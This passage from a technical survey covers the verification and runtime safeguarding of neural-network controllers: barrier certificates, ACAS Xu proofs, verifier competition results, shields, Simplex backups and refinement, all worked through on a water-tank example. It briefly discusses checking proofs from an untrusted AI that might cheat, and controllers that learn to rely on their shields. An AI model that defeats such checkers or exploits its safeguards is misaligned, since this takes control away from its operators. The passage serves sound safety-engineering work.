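*Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) states this theorem for systems that move in steps, and describes how to search for a V that makes the bound as small as possible. If c were zero, the bound would be V(start) however long the system runs. But as *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) explains, a V with c equal to zero presupposes that the system is stable, and may not exist. The theorem therefore allows a small rise.

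Suppose that engineers find a V for the tank with V(start) = 10⁻⁷ and c = 10⁻⁹. For a year of 8,760 hourly steps, the bound is

10⁻⁷ + 8,760 × 10⁻⁹ = 8.86 × 10⁻⁶

That is less than a hundredth of the one-in-a-thousand chance the operator was willing to accept. Almost all of the bound comes from the second term, so the bound for ten years is nearly ten times as large.

The bound can be far above the true probability. If the controller always pumps 0.4 and demand is uniform and independent, the function V = (x − 5)²/16 has the three properties and rises on average by 1/1,200 per step. For a tank that starts at 5, this gives a bound of 8.3% over 100 steps, but the level leaves its limits in only about 0.1% of runs. Over a year, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Dynamic programming can compute the exact probability by working backwards one step at a time, but this takes too much computing for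 large systems. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) describes certificates as a substitute that takes less computing but gives only a bound.

A very small bound also depends on the model being equally reliable. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given hour, its chance of being wrong at some point in a year is roughly a thousand times the bound of 8.86 × 10⁻⁶.

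### Aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers have tried most of these methods on ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. It tracks one approaching aircraft and regularly advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Its designers stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older aircraft computers. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), neural networks of about 3 megabytes can replace the table, but they came without a proof that they prevent collisions.

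The replacement consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network takes five numbers that describe the encounter, scores the five possible advisories, and issues the one with the lowest score.

#### The networks alone

Researchers first wrote ten properties of the networks alone. One is that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. Checking a property on one network originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. Checking is now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 tools in this annual contest answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds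 for many of them.

Even if all 186 answers had been favourable, they would not have shown that the aircraft stay apart. Each property concerns a single advisory, and a drone that turns left on one advisory and right on the next can fly straight into the intruder. A proof of safety therefore has to account for how the aircraft move, as *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues.

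#### The closed loop

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) includes the aircraft's motion in its analysis. It divides the possible encounters into small cells and works backwards from collisions to find which earlier cells could lead to them. The system was unsafe even under assumptions that favoured it: perfect sensors, a drone that followed advice instantly and flew ideal manoeuvres, and an intruder that flew straight. This result applies to networks that imitate an early prototype, and later versions may behave differently.

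Most closed-loop tools work forwards in time and cover only a limited period. Sasaki and colleagues report on an annual comparison of these tools that includes a related system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. Three tools each settled the cases they tried in less than half a second, but the cases covered only ten seconds of flight, and the intruder's starting height relative to the aircraft varied by only four feet.

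#### Joining two kinds of proof

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) removed the time limit. Differential dynamic logic is a language for proving claims about programs that interact with differential equations. Theorem provers for it can handle the physics but not a large network. According to slides published by the Topos Institute, this is because networks are massive and have no individually meaningful parts from which a prover could build an argument.

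Teuber and colleagues therefore split the proof into two parts. They start from a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are allowed in each situation without choosing among them. For a car following another, the envelope always allows full braking and allows other accelerations only if the gap is large enough. A theorem prover shows that any controller that obeys the envelope avoids a crash, however long the trip. A network verifier then shows that the network obeys the envelope everywhere in the invariant. The tank's proof has the same two parts: an argument about the water gives the rule for u, and a table shows that the network obeys it.

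The second part is harder for cars and aircraft because most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and these envelopes contain squares and products. Braking distance, for example, grows with the square of speed. Teuber and colleagues wrote a program that encloses the curves between straight lines, splits the problem into linear questions, and checks each apparent counterexample against the original curves. For collision avoidance, the program produced about 19,000 questions, while simple splitting could have produced 39 trillion.

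The program checked eight networks of 270 neurons each for the system that advises climbing or descending, one for each previous advisory. For intruders in level flight, it proved two of the networks safe for unlimited time, in 17 and 21 minutes. The other six are unsafe. In one encounter, the network reverses an earlier advisory to climb, and six seconds later the two aircraft almost collide. The program then listed every region of unsafe encounters, which took about four to five and a half hours per network and produced 49,428 regions for one of them. Engineers can use such a list to retrain the network or to decide where a backup controller must take over.

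The two positive results are limited in scope. Teuber and colleagues did not analyse "clear of conflict" advisories, and when they let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found near-collisions for these two networks as well. But the method also exposed a flaw in an airship controller that tests had missed. The controller performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its range, because unlikely sequences of wind could make it fail, much as a hot spell makes the controller that always pumps 0.4 fail.

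### What the tools can handle in 2026

The size of network that a tool can verify depends heavily on what it has to prove.

| Task | Network | What the proof covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 138 million parameters | Small changes to single images | 20 minutes allowed on average | Ladner and colleagues |
| ACAS Xu, networks alone | 300 neurons | Single advisories | Often about 2 seconds | Ladner and colleagues |
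| Climb-or-descend advice | 270 neurons | All encounters with level intruders, without a time limit | 17 to 21 minutes | Teuber and colleagues |
| Quadrotor drone | 192 neurons | 5 seconds of flight, 12 state variables | 33 seconds to 58 minutes | Sasaki and colleagues |

The image classifier has by far the largest network, but its proofs cover only a few pictures and slight variations of them. A controller's proof has to cover every state the equipment may reach.

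A set of questions about power grids is closer to a real application. The networks, with up to 680,000 parameters, predict how to run a grid's generators for a given load. The tools have to show that the prediction never breaks the limits on power flow, generation or voltage by more than a set tolerance. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 questions, showing that the predictions stayed within the tolerance in 62. The questions cover only a grid in a steady state with loads close to a known example, not the seconds after a power line fails.

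Tools can also check neural certificates if the physics is built into the network. Three tools in the same contest settled all 12 questions about safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables. Half of the certificates were wrong, so training alone does not make a certificate trustworthy.

Closed-loop problems remain much smaller. None of the networks in Sasaki and colleagues' comparison has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the largest systems have 12 state variables. The four tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though one became much faster. On the quadrotor, one tool finished in 33 seconds and another took 58 minutes. A third succeeded only after its developers shrank the range of each starting value to a hundredth.

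Simulations suggest that the controller keeps a docking spacecraft within its speed limit, but no tool could prove it. The limit is a nonlinear function of the distance to the target. In one tool, the computed set of reachable states grew too large to be useful.

The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. One tool took 412 seconds to verify a robot controller trained in the ordinary way, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Small modelling choices can change the result. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller works if it acts every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool treats controllers as acting continuously, and under that assumption the same controller fails.

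#### Wrong answers

Verifiers have bugs too. In VNN-COMP, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Despite that penalty, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Ladner and colleagues do not separate false proofs from bad counterexamples, although a false proof is much more dangerous. Teuber and colleagues built their program on an earlier version of nnenum, so their proofs rely on that version being free of such errors.

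The contest organisers can penalise a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. On 200 questions about small image networks, the tool ACT reported a proof every time, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 proofs. ACT may have a better method or a bug. We can't tell which from the results, because the people who set these questions had removed most of those with counterexamples. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, three of ACT's answers were counted as wrong.

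Two researchers had an AI coding agent write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main contest, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and gave no wrong answers. AI can evidently write a good verifier, but giving no wrong answers in one contest does not prove that Vibecheck's future answers will be right.

### Letting an untrusted AI search for proofs

Nobody needs to trust a verifier if it produces a proof that a simpler program can check. For the middle row of the tank's table, an AI system can show that the network never pumps too much between levels 4 and 8 by submitting the instruction "add u ≤ 1 and x ≤ 8". The sum is u + x ≤ 9. Breaking the rule would require u + x to be above 9.2, so the network can't break it in this range. For larger networks, the AI also has to supply a weight for each inequality. Finding the right weights may take hours,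 but the checker only has to multiply and add.

A complete certificate for the tank lists the three ranges of x and an instruction of this kind for each limit in each range. The checker confirms that every sum is correct and that the ranges leave no gap between 1 and 9. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, a sum comes out wrong or a range is missing, and the checker rejects the certificate.

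Vojdani (2026) compares kinds of evidence about software in his lecture *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*. AI agents produce counterexamples and explanations, but they make things up. A checker solves this problem for any claim that comes with a certificate, but an AI's explanation of why a controller is safe could still be made up if it has no certificate.

Most neural network verifiers do not yet produce certificates for their proofs. The verification contest VNN-COMP requires a counterexample for each claimed violation but accepts a claimed proof without a certificate. Ladner and colleagues name certificates as a long-term goal for the contest.

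### What a checked proof leaves open

The checker has to read the same network that will run the pump. If it reads an older version, even a correct proof applies to the wrong controller. Networks also rarely receive physical quantities directly. The tank's network might receive (x − 5)/4 instead of x, and someone has to prove that the conversion is right. The Topos Institute slides list this proof as a separate step, with question marks in place of a tool.

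Sensor errors raise a similar problem. The tank's network keeps the tank within its limits even if the level reading is off by up to 1.8 in either direction, because its pumping changes by only a quarter of the error. An engineer can add this to the proof in a few lines. But if the sensor sticks at 3, the network pumps at full power until the tank spills, and only a runtime check can detect the fault.

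Camera input is much harder to handle, because no formula describes every image a camera could capture of a runway. One set of questions in VNN-COMP concerns a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A second network replaces the camera and generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. Nine tools answered all 60 questions, but the answers apply only to images that the second network can generate, which may not include a wet runway at dusk.

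The proof also treats the network as a mathematical formula, whereas a computer runs compiled code. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after every operation, so the order of additions can affect the last digits of the result. A compiler may change that order, and a graphics processor may add in a different order from an ordinary processor. For this reason, VNN-COMP tests every counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, can account for rounding in their own calculations.

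Rounding hardly matters for the tank, since the worst case leaves a margin of 0.2 and the errors are around a millionth. It can matter for ACAS Xu, which issues the advisory with the lowest score. If the scores for left and right are almost equal, a rounding error can change the advisory from one to the other.

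## Enforcing the specification while the system runs

If the tank's AI controller is a network too large for any verifier, the operator can still enforce the rule from the tank's proof, 1.6 − x ≤ u ≤ 9.2 − x, by having a small program called a shield check each action before it reaches the pump. For example, suppose the level is 1.3 and the AI proposes to pump 0.1. If the town drew 0.6, the level would fall to 0.8. The rule requires at least 1.6 − 1.3 = 0.3, so the shield raises the command to 0.3, and the next level lies between 1.0 and 1.4. The pump can satisfy the rule from any of those levels, so the tank stays within its limits whatever the AI proposes.

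The shield does the same small calculation however large the controller's network is. Checking at run time is therefore the better choice when a network is too large to verify, when it works from camera images, or when its developers retrain it every week. A proof in advance, however, adds no delay while the system runs, and it shows that the network's own actions are acceptable, so nothing has to interrupt them.

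In many designs, engineers prove in advance that a rule keeps the system safe, and a program checks at run time that each action obeys it. Neural certificates allow a similar split between proof and run-time checking. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks a certificate's conditions while the system runs, and only for the near future, instead of proving them beforehand for every state.

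A shield enforces only its rule. If the AI keeps proposing 0.1 during a hot spell, the shield will hold the tank at exactly 1, with no water in reserve for a fire.

### Handing control to a backup

A shield corrects one command at a time. In the older Simplex design, a monitor switches control from the main controller to a simpler one. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a real inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright by swinging an arm beneath it.

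They first chose the backup controller, a linear formula that sets the motor voltage from two angles and their speeds. Next they estimated the region of states from which this backup can bring the pole back upright, and defined an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the region's edge. A neural network normally sets the voltage every 4 milliseconds, and the monitor computes the index every 2 milliseconds. If the index reaches 1, or the network misses its deadline, the backup takes over. The network regains control only when the index falls below 0.1, because a single threshold could make control switch back and forth between the two. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards a fall, and the backup recovered it.

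The switch can come too late if one bad command carries the pole from inside the region to a state beyond recovery, so the monitor should test the predicted next state instead of the present one. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out to save computing time. They argued that their region was a cautious estimate, and found no unrecoverable state when they sampled its edge with the model's parameters varied by 5%. These tests are good evidence, but they are not a proof.

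Predicting one step ahead may not be enough either. Suppose the tank's pump motor has to cool for three steps after it stops. At a level of 2, stopping looks safe because the level will still be at least 1.4 one step later, but after three steps it may be 0.2. The switching rule therefore has to forbid stopping below 2.8. In general, it must keep the system in states from which the backup can still recover, which are only some of the states within the limits.

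*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup does not have to do the main controller's job. Nesti and colleagues also equipped a corridor-driving rover with a backup that only lowers the speed limit near obstacles and stops the rover when one is very close. A person then has to release the rover. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in its path, the safety stop came within a tenth of a second.

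The tank drains when the pump is off, so stopping the pump does not work as a fallback. The backup could instead be the proven controller that pumps at 0.6 below a level of 5 and at 0.2 otherwise. But that controller can miss the refill deadline in a hot spell. If the AI may resume control only once the level reaches 3, the backup could then stay in control until the weather changes. A backup that pumps at 1 below a level of 3 avoids this.

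### Plans in place of a proven backup

Proving a backup controller safe can be hard when the equations are nonlinear. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for such a proof by storing plans. At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and the backup controller extends it into a plan, which is a sequence of commands that ends in a safe state, such as a car parked at the roadside. A decision module then simulates the plan and accepts it only if the system stays within its limits throughout and would stay within them forever if it kept repeating the last command.

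If the module accepts the plan, it stores the plan and carries out the first command. If it rejects the plan or runs out of time, it continues with the plan it already has. The system starts with a safe plan, only another safe plan can replace it, and the remainder of a safe plan is still safe one step later. The system therefore stays safe even if both controllers are faulty, provided that the model and the decision module are correct. A module that rejected every plan would also keep the system safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the main controller keeps full control if each of its commands can be followed by a safe sequence of commands, the other controller always finds such a sequence, and the module always accepts the resulting plan.

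In tests on simulated F-16 aircraft, the design used neural networks for ACAS Xu as the backup. On their own, these networks let two of three aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, the closest approach was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500. In another simulation, the module rejected ten proposals from a controller steering 12 robots, and every robot still reached its target.

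Checking seven robots took about 2 milliseconds, but checking aircraft takes much longer. The laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers chose a new command every two seconds.

Fixed plans also fail for the tank. Since demand may be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, each step adds 0.4 to the uncertainty about the level. After 21 steps the uncertainty is 8.4, which is wider than the permitted range, so no fixed pumping sequence is safe indefinitely. A stored plan would have to end by handing over to a proven safe controller that reads the level.

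### Shields for discrete models

When a model has finitely many states, a program can compute the shield by solving a game like the one in a realisability check. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) counts a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that avoids violations forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is safe. For the tank with the cooling motor, each state would combine a band of levels with the number of steps the motor must still rest.

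*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places for the shield. The shield can come before the AI and supply a list of permitted actions to choose from, or come after the AI and replace a chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

A shield of this kind never interferes with a controller that already meets the specification. But *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that if the specification limits a probability, no shield can have this property and still guarantee the limit. Suppose the operator accepts a 0.1% chance of a shortage each year, and summers are equally likely to be hot or wet. Running the tank low saves electricity but brings a 0.2% chance of a shortage in either kind of summer. A controller that runs the tank low only in hot summers, or only in wet ones, meets the limit, but one that does so in both exceeds it. During a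 hot summer, the shield cannot determine what the controller would have done in a wet one, so it must either block some acceptable controllers or let an unacceptable one through.

Shields also need a model of the system. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees a limit on the probability of a safety violation with little loss of performance, but only if engineers know the part of the system's behaviour that matters for safety. The paper calls this assumption strong and notes that most shielding methods make it.

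### Barrier functions for continuous models

For quantities that vary smoothly, engineers often use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the tank's lower limit, h = x − 1. When the system moves in steps, the filter requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining margin that one step may use up. With demand at its worst, this becomes

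u ≥ 0.6 − γ(x − 1)

If γ is 1, this is the shield's lower limit, 1.6 − x, and the filter acts only below a level of 1.6. If γ is 0.5, the filter acts below 2.2, and at a level of 1.3 it requires 0.45 instead of 0.3. A smaller γ makes the filter act earlier and more gradually. In continuous time, the condition is that h never falls faster than a chosen multiple of its own value.

The filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. When it has to set several actions at once, the choice is usually a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

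The method works only if the equipment can meet the condition at every safe state, a requirement that *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) includes in its definition. The tank would fail this requirement if demand could reach 1.2, which is more than the pump can supply. Similarly, a vehicle coasting towards an obstacle may be unable to brake in time. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, encountered such states in simulated robots. They allowed the filter to break its condition at a penalty so that it always returned some action, but in those states it no longer guarantees safety.

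Finding a valid h is the hard part. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) obtained one for an F-16 by simulating a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. At each moment, a program calculates how close the aircraft would come to its limits if it began the turn now, and uses that margin as h. As the margin shrinks, the filter mixes more of the backup's commands into the pilot's.

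In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) start instead from an invariant set that engineers have already computed and turn it into a barrier function with one tuning parameter. They also train a faster approximation of their filter, but the guarantee covers only the exact version.

### Checking the model against incoming data

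All these safeguards depend on the world model. Ammann therefore wants systems to check, as an extra layer of defence, whether new observations still fit it. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that derives this check from the model engineers used in the safety proof and proves the check correct. At every step, the check tests whether the model allows the change that the sensors have just measured, which is the same test that conformance testing applies to a log.

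*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to imprecise sensors. If each reading of the tank's level may be off by 0.1, a single step is not enough to detect a leak of 0.05. Adding up many steps helps, because total outflow equals the first level plus all the pumping minus the last level, and this total is off by at most 0.2 however many steps it covers. When demand is at its peak of 0.6, the monitor is certain to detect the leak within nine steps. When demand is 0.4, the monitor never detects the leak, but the leak does no harm because the proof already covers the combined outflow of 0.45.

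This kind of check detects a broken assumption only after the fact, so the system needs a margin to stay safe until then. If the shield enforces a lower limit of 1.6 instead of 1, a single step with a demand of 1.2 still leaves the tank at 1 or above. The response must not rely on the failed assumption. For example, the pump could go to full power while the operator receives an alarm and cuts off water to the town's car washes. Engineers have to plan this response in advance, because the original proof doesn't show which actions are safe once the assumption fails.

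A broken assumption sometimes goes unnoticed until there is an accident. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) simulated a small racing car and cut the track's friction by over 40% without adjusting the filter. The car crashed in 10 of 60 laps with a permissive filter (γ = 0.55) but never with a cautious one (γ = 0.08).

They then varied γ with how familiar the car's sensor readings were to the driving network. This version did not crash either, and it lapped half a second faster than the cautious filter. It could not measure friction, but it worked because the unfamiliar places were sharp corners, where grip matters most. On a familiar corner that had iced over, the filter would have stayed permissive.

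### Measured benefits and costs

The racing car test also shows how much a filter reduces performance when its assumptions hold. Two other tests give comparable figures. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, added a shield to a controller for a simulated grid. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) tests an assistance system that shares control with a pilot and develops faults.

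| System | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Cost or interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, normal grip (Borquez and Fisac) | 45 of 60 laps end in a crash | No crashes | Laps take 30 to 31 seconds instead of 24 |
| Power grid (Malik) | Grid runs for 164 of 200 steps on average | 188 steps | No loss: the controller's score rises by 32% |
| Faulty pilot assistance (*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*) | Tracking error 8% to 77% worse than the pilot alone | Within 14% of the pilot alone | Filter active 67% to 100% of the time |

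The car's loss of speed is smaller than it looks, because the unprotected car's 24-second average covers only the 15 laps it finished. On the grid, the shield raised performance, since a controller earns no more reward once the grid collapses. But the shield alone did not keep the grid running. When a shielded controller chose actions at random, the grid lasted only 102 steps. The shield simulates only a short way ahead, so it can approve actions that cause trouble later, such as stopping the tank's pump at level 2.

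A safeguard that acts as often as the one in the pilot study is in effect doing the flying much of the time. That is reasonable during a fault, but in normal operation it would mean that the main controller is poor or the filter is too cautious.

The most realistic test was on an F-16 in September 2024, when a human pilot played the part of the untrusted controller and deliberately tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. The filter kept the aircraft above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and out of forbidden airspace every time. It also capped the commanded load at the 4 g limit, but the aircraft overshot the command by fractions of a g. When the pilot pushed against the filter near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down. The filter also began to act quite far from the floor. The formal guarantee applies only to a simplified model that treats the aircraft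 as a single point and ignores wind.

A simple limit can also constrain a language model. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) lets such models fly real drones through a server that enforces a boundary. In a single trial, a script ordered a drone to a point 30 metres outside the boundary. The server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and then landed.

Some of the performance is lost because the shield acts too late. A shield that interferes as little as possible does nothing until the last moment, when the only safe action left may be a poor one (*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Similarly, a driver who sees an obstacle earlier can steer around it instead of braking hard.

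Enforcing a specification usually takes little computing time, but that time can grow quickly. Gadipudi and colleagues' filter checks every pair of robots, so the number of constraints rises with the square of the team's size. For 20 robots, the filter needed 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between actions. For the pendulum, the slowest exchange with the neural network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

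### When the sensors are wrong

A filter needs fresh measurements with justified error bounds, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). If the tank's sensor reads 1.3 when the true level is 1.2, the shield requires only 0.3 (1.6 minus the reading), which may leave the tank at 0.9. If readings can be off by 0.1, the shield should require 1.7 minus the reading instead.

*The Space-Time Transform* (2026) measured the effect of such a margin. With noisy readings, standard barrier filters kept the system safe in 64% of runs, and adding a margin raised this to 100%. Smoothing the readings before they reached the filter lowered it to zero. A smoothed reading does not respond immediately to the control action, so the action no longer appeared in the filter's condition and the filter had nothing to adjust.

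Margins did not always help. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated delivery drones whose satellite navigation was wrong in the most dangerous way. They calculated the worst traffic situation that the faulty readings allowed. Using this worst case in a barrier filter that corrected the drones' actions brought no measurable benefit, but feeding it to the neural network as if it were the true situation cut near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per run.

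The barrier filter nearly always found an action that met its condition, so the condition itself was a poor indicator of safety. It covered only the next second, whereas the network had learned to resolve encounters over many steps. Correcting the input has drawbacks too. It raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per run when navigation signals were good, and its safety depends entirely on the network's reactions, which have not been proven safe.

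### Controllers that lean on their shields

Developers often leave the filter on during training so that the robot does not damage itself. Gadipudi and colleagues trained a controller this way with a standard method, and it collided in 98% of episodes once they removed the filter. The filter can correct an unsafe command to the same action that a safe command would produce, so training had never penalized the controller for unsafe commands. The filter had also prevented every near-collision, so the controller had never encountered one.

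In a second method, they trained the controller on the corrected actions instead of the ones it proposed, and had it imitate the filter in artificial near-collisions. Without a filter, controllers that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, although some versions that saw the whole scene collided in up to 8%. *CBF-RL* (2025) has the same aim but also rewards safe actions, and reports a humanoid robot that climbs stairs without a filter.

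A controller's dependence on its safety filter does no harm as long as the filter stays on, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) observes. It may even be efficient. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as any safe controller, provided that the filter prevents every violation, restricts the controller no more than necessary, and is also the one used in deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the controller learns tactics that avoid needless corrections.

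A controller trained behind the shield may come to rely on it, leaving one layer of protection instead of two. A tank controller, for example, might learn to propose no pumping and let the shield supply the minimum. The recorded levels would look acceptable until the shield's computer failed, and in a hot spell the level would go outside its limits one step later. The operator can detect this reliance beforehand by running the controller in simulation with the shield off, and by recording how often the shield corrects it.

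## Revising a specification, model or controller without starting again

A year after the neural network takes over the tank's pump, the town connects a row of new hydrants. The fire brigade reports that demand can now surge to 1.2 a step. A surge lasts at most three steps, and at least two ordinary steps follow it. The old proof assumed that demand never exceeds 0.6, so it no longer applies to this town, even though the network, the pump and the specification are unchanged.

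A model of a power grid may take years to build, and the grid's operators change equipment, settings and rules all the time. Engineers could redo a one-line model from scratch in an afternoon, but for a grid they need to know how much of the old evidence still holds after each change.

### Which changes keep a guarantee

A safety guarantee covers every behaviour that the model allows. It still holds after a change that removes behaviours from the model or makes the requirement easier to meet. If a change adds behaviours or makes the requirement harder to meet, someone must find a new proof before the guarantee applies again.

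| What changes | The old guarantee still holds | The guarantee needs a new proof |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The lower limit falls from 1 to 0.9 | The lower limit rises from 1 to 1.2 |
| Assumption | Demand stays between 0.25 and 0.55 | Demand can reach 0.7 |
| Model | An engineer removes a sensor fault that cannot occur | An engineer adds a leak |
| Controller | The new controller only takes actions that the proof already allows | Developers retrain the network, and nobody has checked its actions |
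| Hardware | The new pump behaves exactly like the old one | The new pump responds one step late |

A system that needs a new proof may still be safe. For example, if a housing estate raises peak demand to 0.7, the controller has to pump at least 1.7 − x instead of 1.6 − x, and the tank's network already pumps that much.

Narrowing an assumption creates a risk only for later proofs, which may rely on the new range even if the town doesn't stay within it.

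Many changes remove some behaviours and add others. For example, a new level sensor may be more accurate than the old one, which removes behaviours, but report later, which adds them. The old guarantee then no longer applies.

### The tank with surges

At level 1, with the pump at full power, a surge leaves the level at 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the range from 1 to 9 is no longer an invariant.

With the pump at full power, the tank loses 0.2 in each surge step, or 0.6 in three. It gains at least 0.4 in each ordinary step, or 0.8 in the two that follow. A reserve of 0.6 is enough for any surge, and the pump can restore it before the next one. The level has to be at least 1.6 whenever a surge may begin, so the operator must start the tank at 1.6 or above.

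| Situation | Lowest safe level | Pumping must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| A surge may begin | 1.6 | 2.6 − x |
| One surge step has passed | 1.4 | 2.4 − x |
| Two surge steps have passed | 1.2 | 2.2 − x |
| Three surge steps have passed | 1.0 | 1.8 − x |
| One ordinary step has passed since the surge | 1.2 | 2.2 − x |

Replacing the lower limit of 1 with 1.6 in the shield's rule does not protect against a surge that begins in the step for which the shield is choosing. The replacement turns u ≥ 1.6 − x into u ≥ 2.2 − x, which keeps the level at 1.6 or above while demand is ordinary. But at a level of 1.6, the new rule lets the controller pump as little as 0.6. If a surge then begins, the level drops to 1.0, and a step later it is at 0.8, below the limit of 1, even with the pump at full power.

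After the first surge step the tank needs 1.4 to get through the other two. So x + u − 1.2 must be at least 1.4, which gives

u ≥ 2.6 − x

The shield can use this rule at every step without having to detect surges, as long as it sets full power whenever 2.6 − x is more than 1. The upper limit, 9.2 − x, stays the same because it depends on the lowest demand.

The network needs no retraining, because it pumps 1 at every level up to 4, and above 2.6 the new rule is met even with the pump off. Someone still has to write this argument down and check it, since the old proof compared the network with a different rule. The network also still tolerates sensor errors of up to 1.8, because the top of the tank determined that limit.

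The refill deadline does not survive. It requires a level below 2 to reach 3 within five steps. If a surge begins when the level is just under 2, the tank may lose 0.6 and regain only 0.8, which leaves it below 2.2. No controller can do better. If surges come as often as the fire brigade's report allows, the tank gains only 0.2 every five steps and needs 35 steps to get from 1.6 to 3. The operator therefore has to relax the deadline, for example by applying it only when the five steps contain no surge:

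G ((x < 2 ∧ G[0,4] d ≤ 0.6) → F[0,5] x ≥ 3)

Surges also make the guarantee far more sensitive to wear in the pump. A pump with a maximum output of 0.6 can meet ordinary demand. Under repeated surges, a pump with a maximum output of p lets the reserve fall by 3(1.2 − p) each time and then restores 2(p − 0.6), so it keeps up only if p is at least 0.96. A pump that has lost 5% of its power is below that threshold, so repeated surges will eventually exhaust any reserve.

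### Refinement

Engineers can prove in general terms which changes are harmless. Their main tool is refinement, which *Refactoring, Refinement, and Reasoning* (Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer, 2014) defines in terms of the states a system can reach. One system refines another if, from the same starting state, it can reach only states that the other can also reach. The comparison may be limited to certain variables, such as the water level.

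As with over-approximation, a safety proof for a system also covers every system that refines it, but a proof that something can happen carries over only the other way, from the refining system to the one it refines. For example, the tank's network refines a controller that picks arbitrarily among the pumping rates the surge rule permits, so a proof that this controller is safe also covers the network.

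Many earlier definitions of refinement compare whole sequences of events. Mitsch and colleagues compare only reachable states, so engineers can change a controller's behavior more freely, for instance to save energy, without invalidating the proof.

Some changes leave the reachable states the same. For example, if several branches of a control program end with the same lines, an engineer can move those lines to one place after the branches join. Mitsch and colleagues proved that, for this kind of restructuring, a guarantee holds for the new program if and only if it holds for the original, so the engineer doesn't need to prove it again.

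Other changes alter the system's behaviour. In earlier robotics projects, engineers replaced a controller that reacts at the instant of an event with one that acts at fixed times, or added sensor errors to a model, and then verified everything again. Mitsch and colleagues instead prove a smaller claim about the difference between the two versions. If both systems repeat the same kind of step forever and the old proof supplies an invariant, the engineer only has to check one step of the new system. If that step, starting from any state that satisfies the invariant, reaches only states that the old system could reach, the new system refines the old one over any number of steps.

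The tank with surges does not refine the old tank, because it can reach lower levels. When a new model does not refine the old one, Mitsch and colleagues let the engineer assume the old invariant, close the unchanged parts of the proof, and prove only the new parts. For the tank, the unchanged part is the argument about spills.

#### Refactorings as theorems

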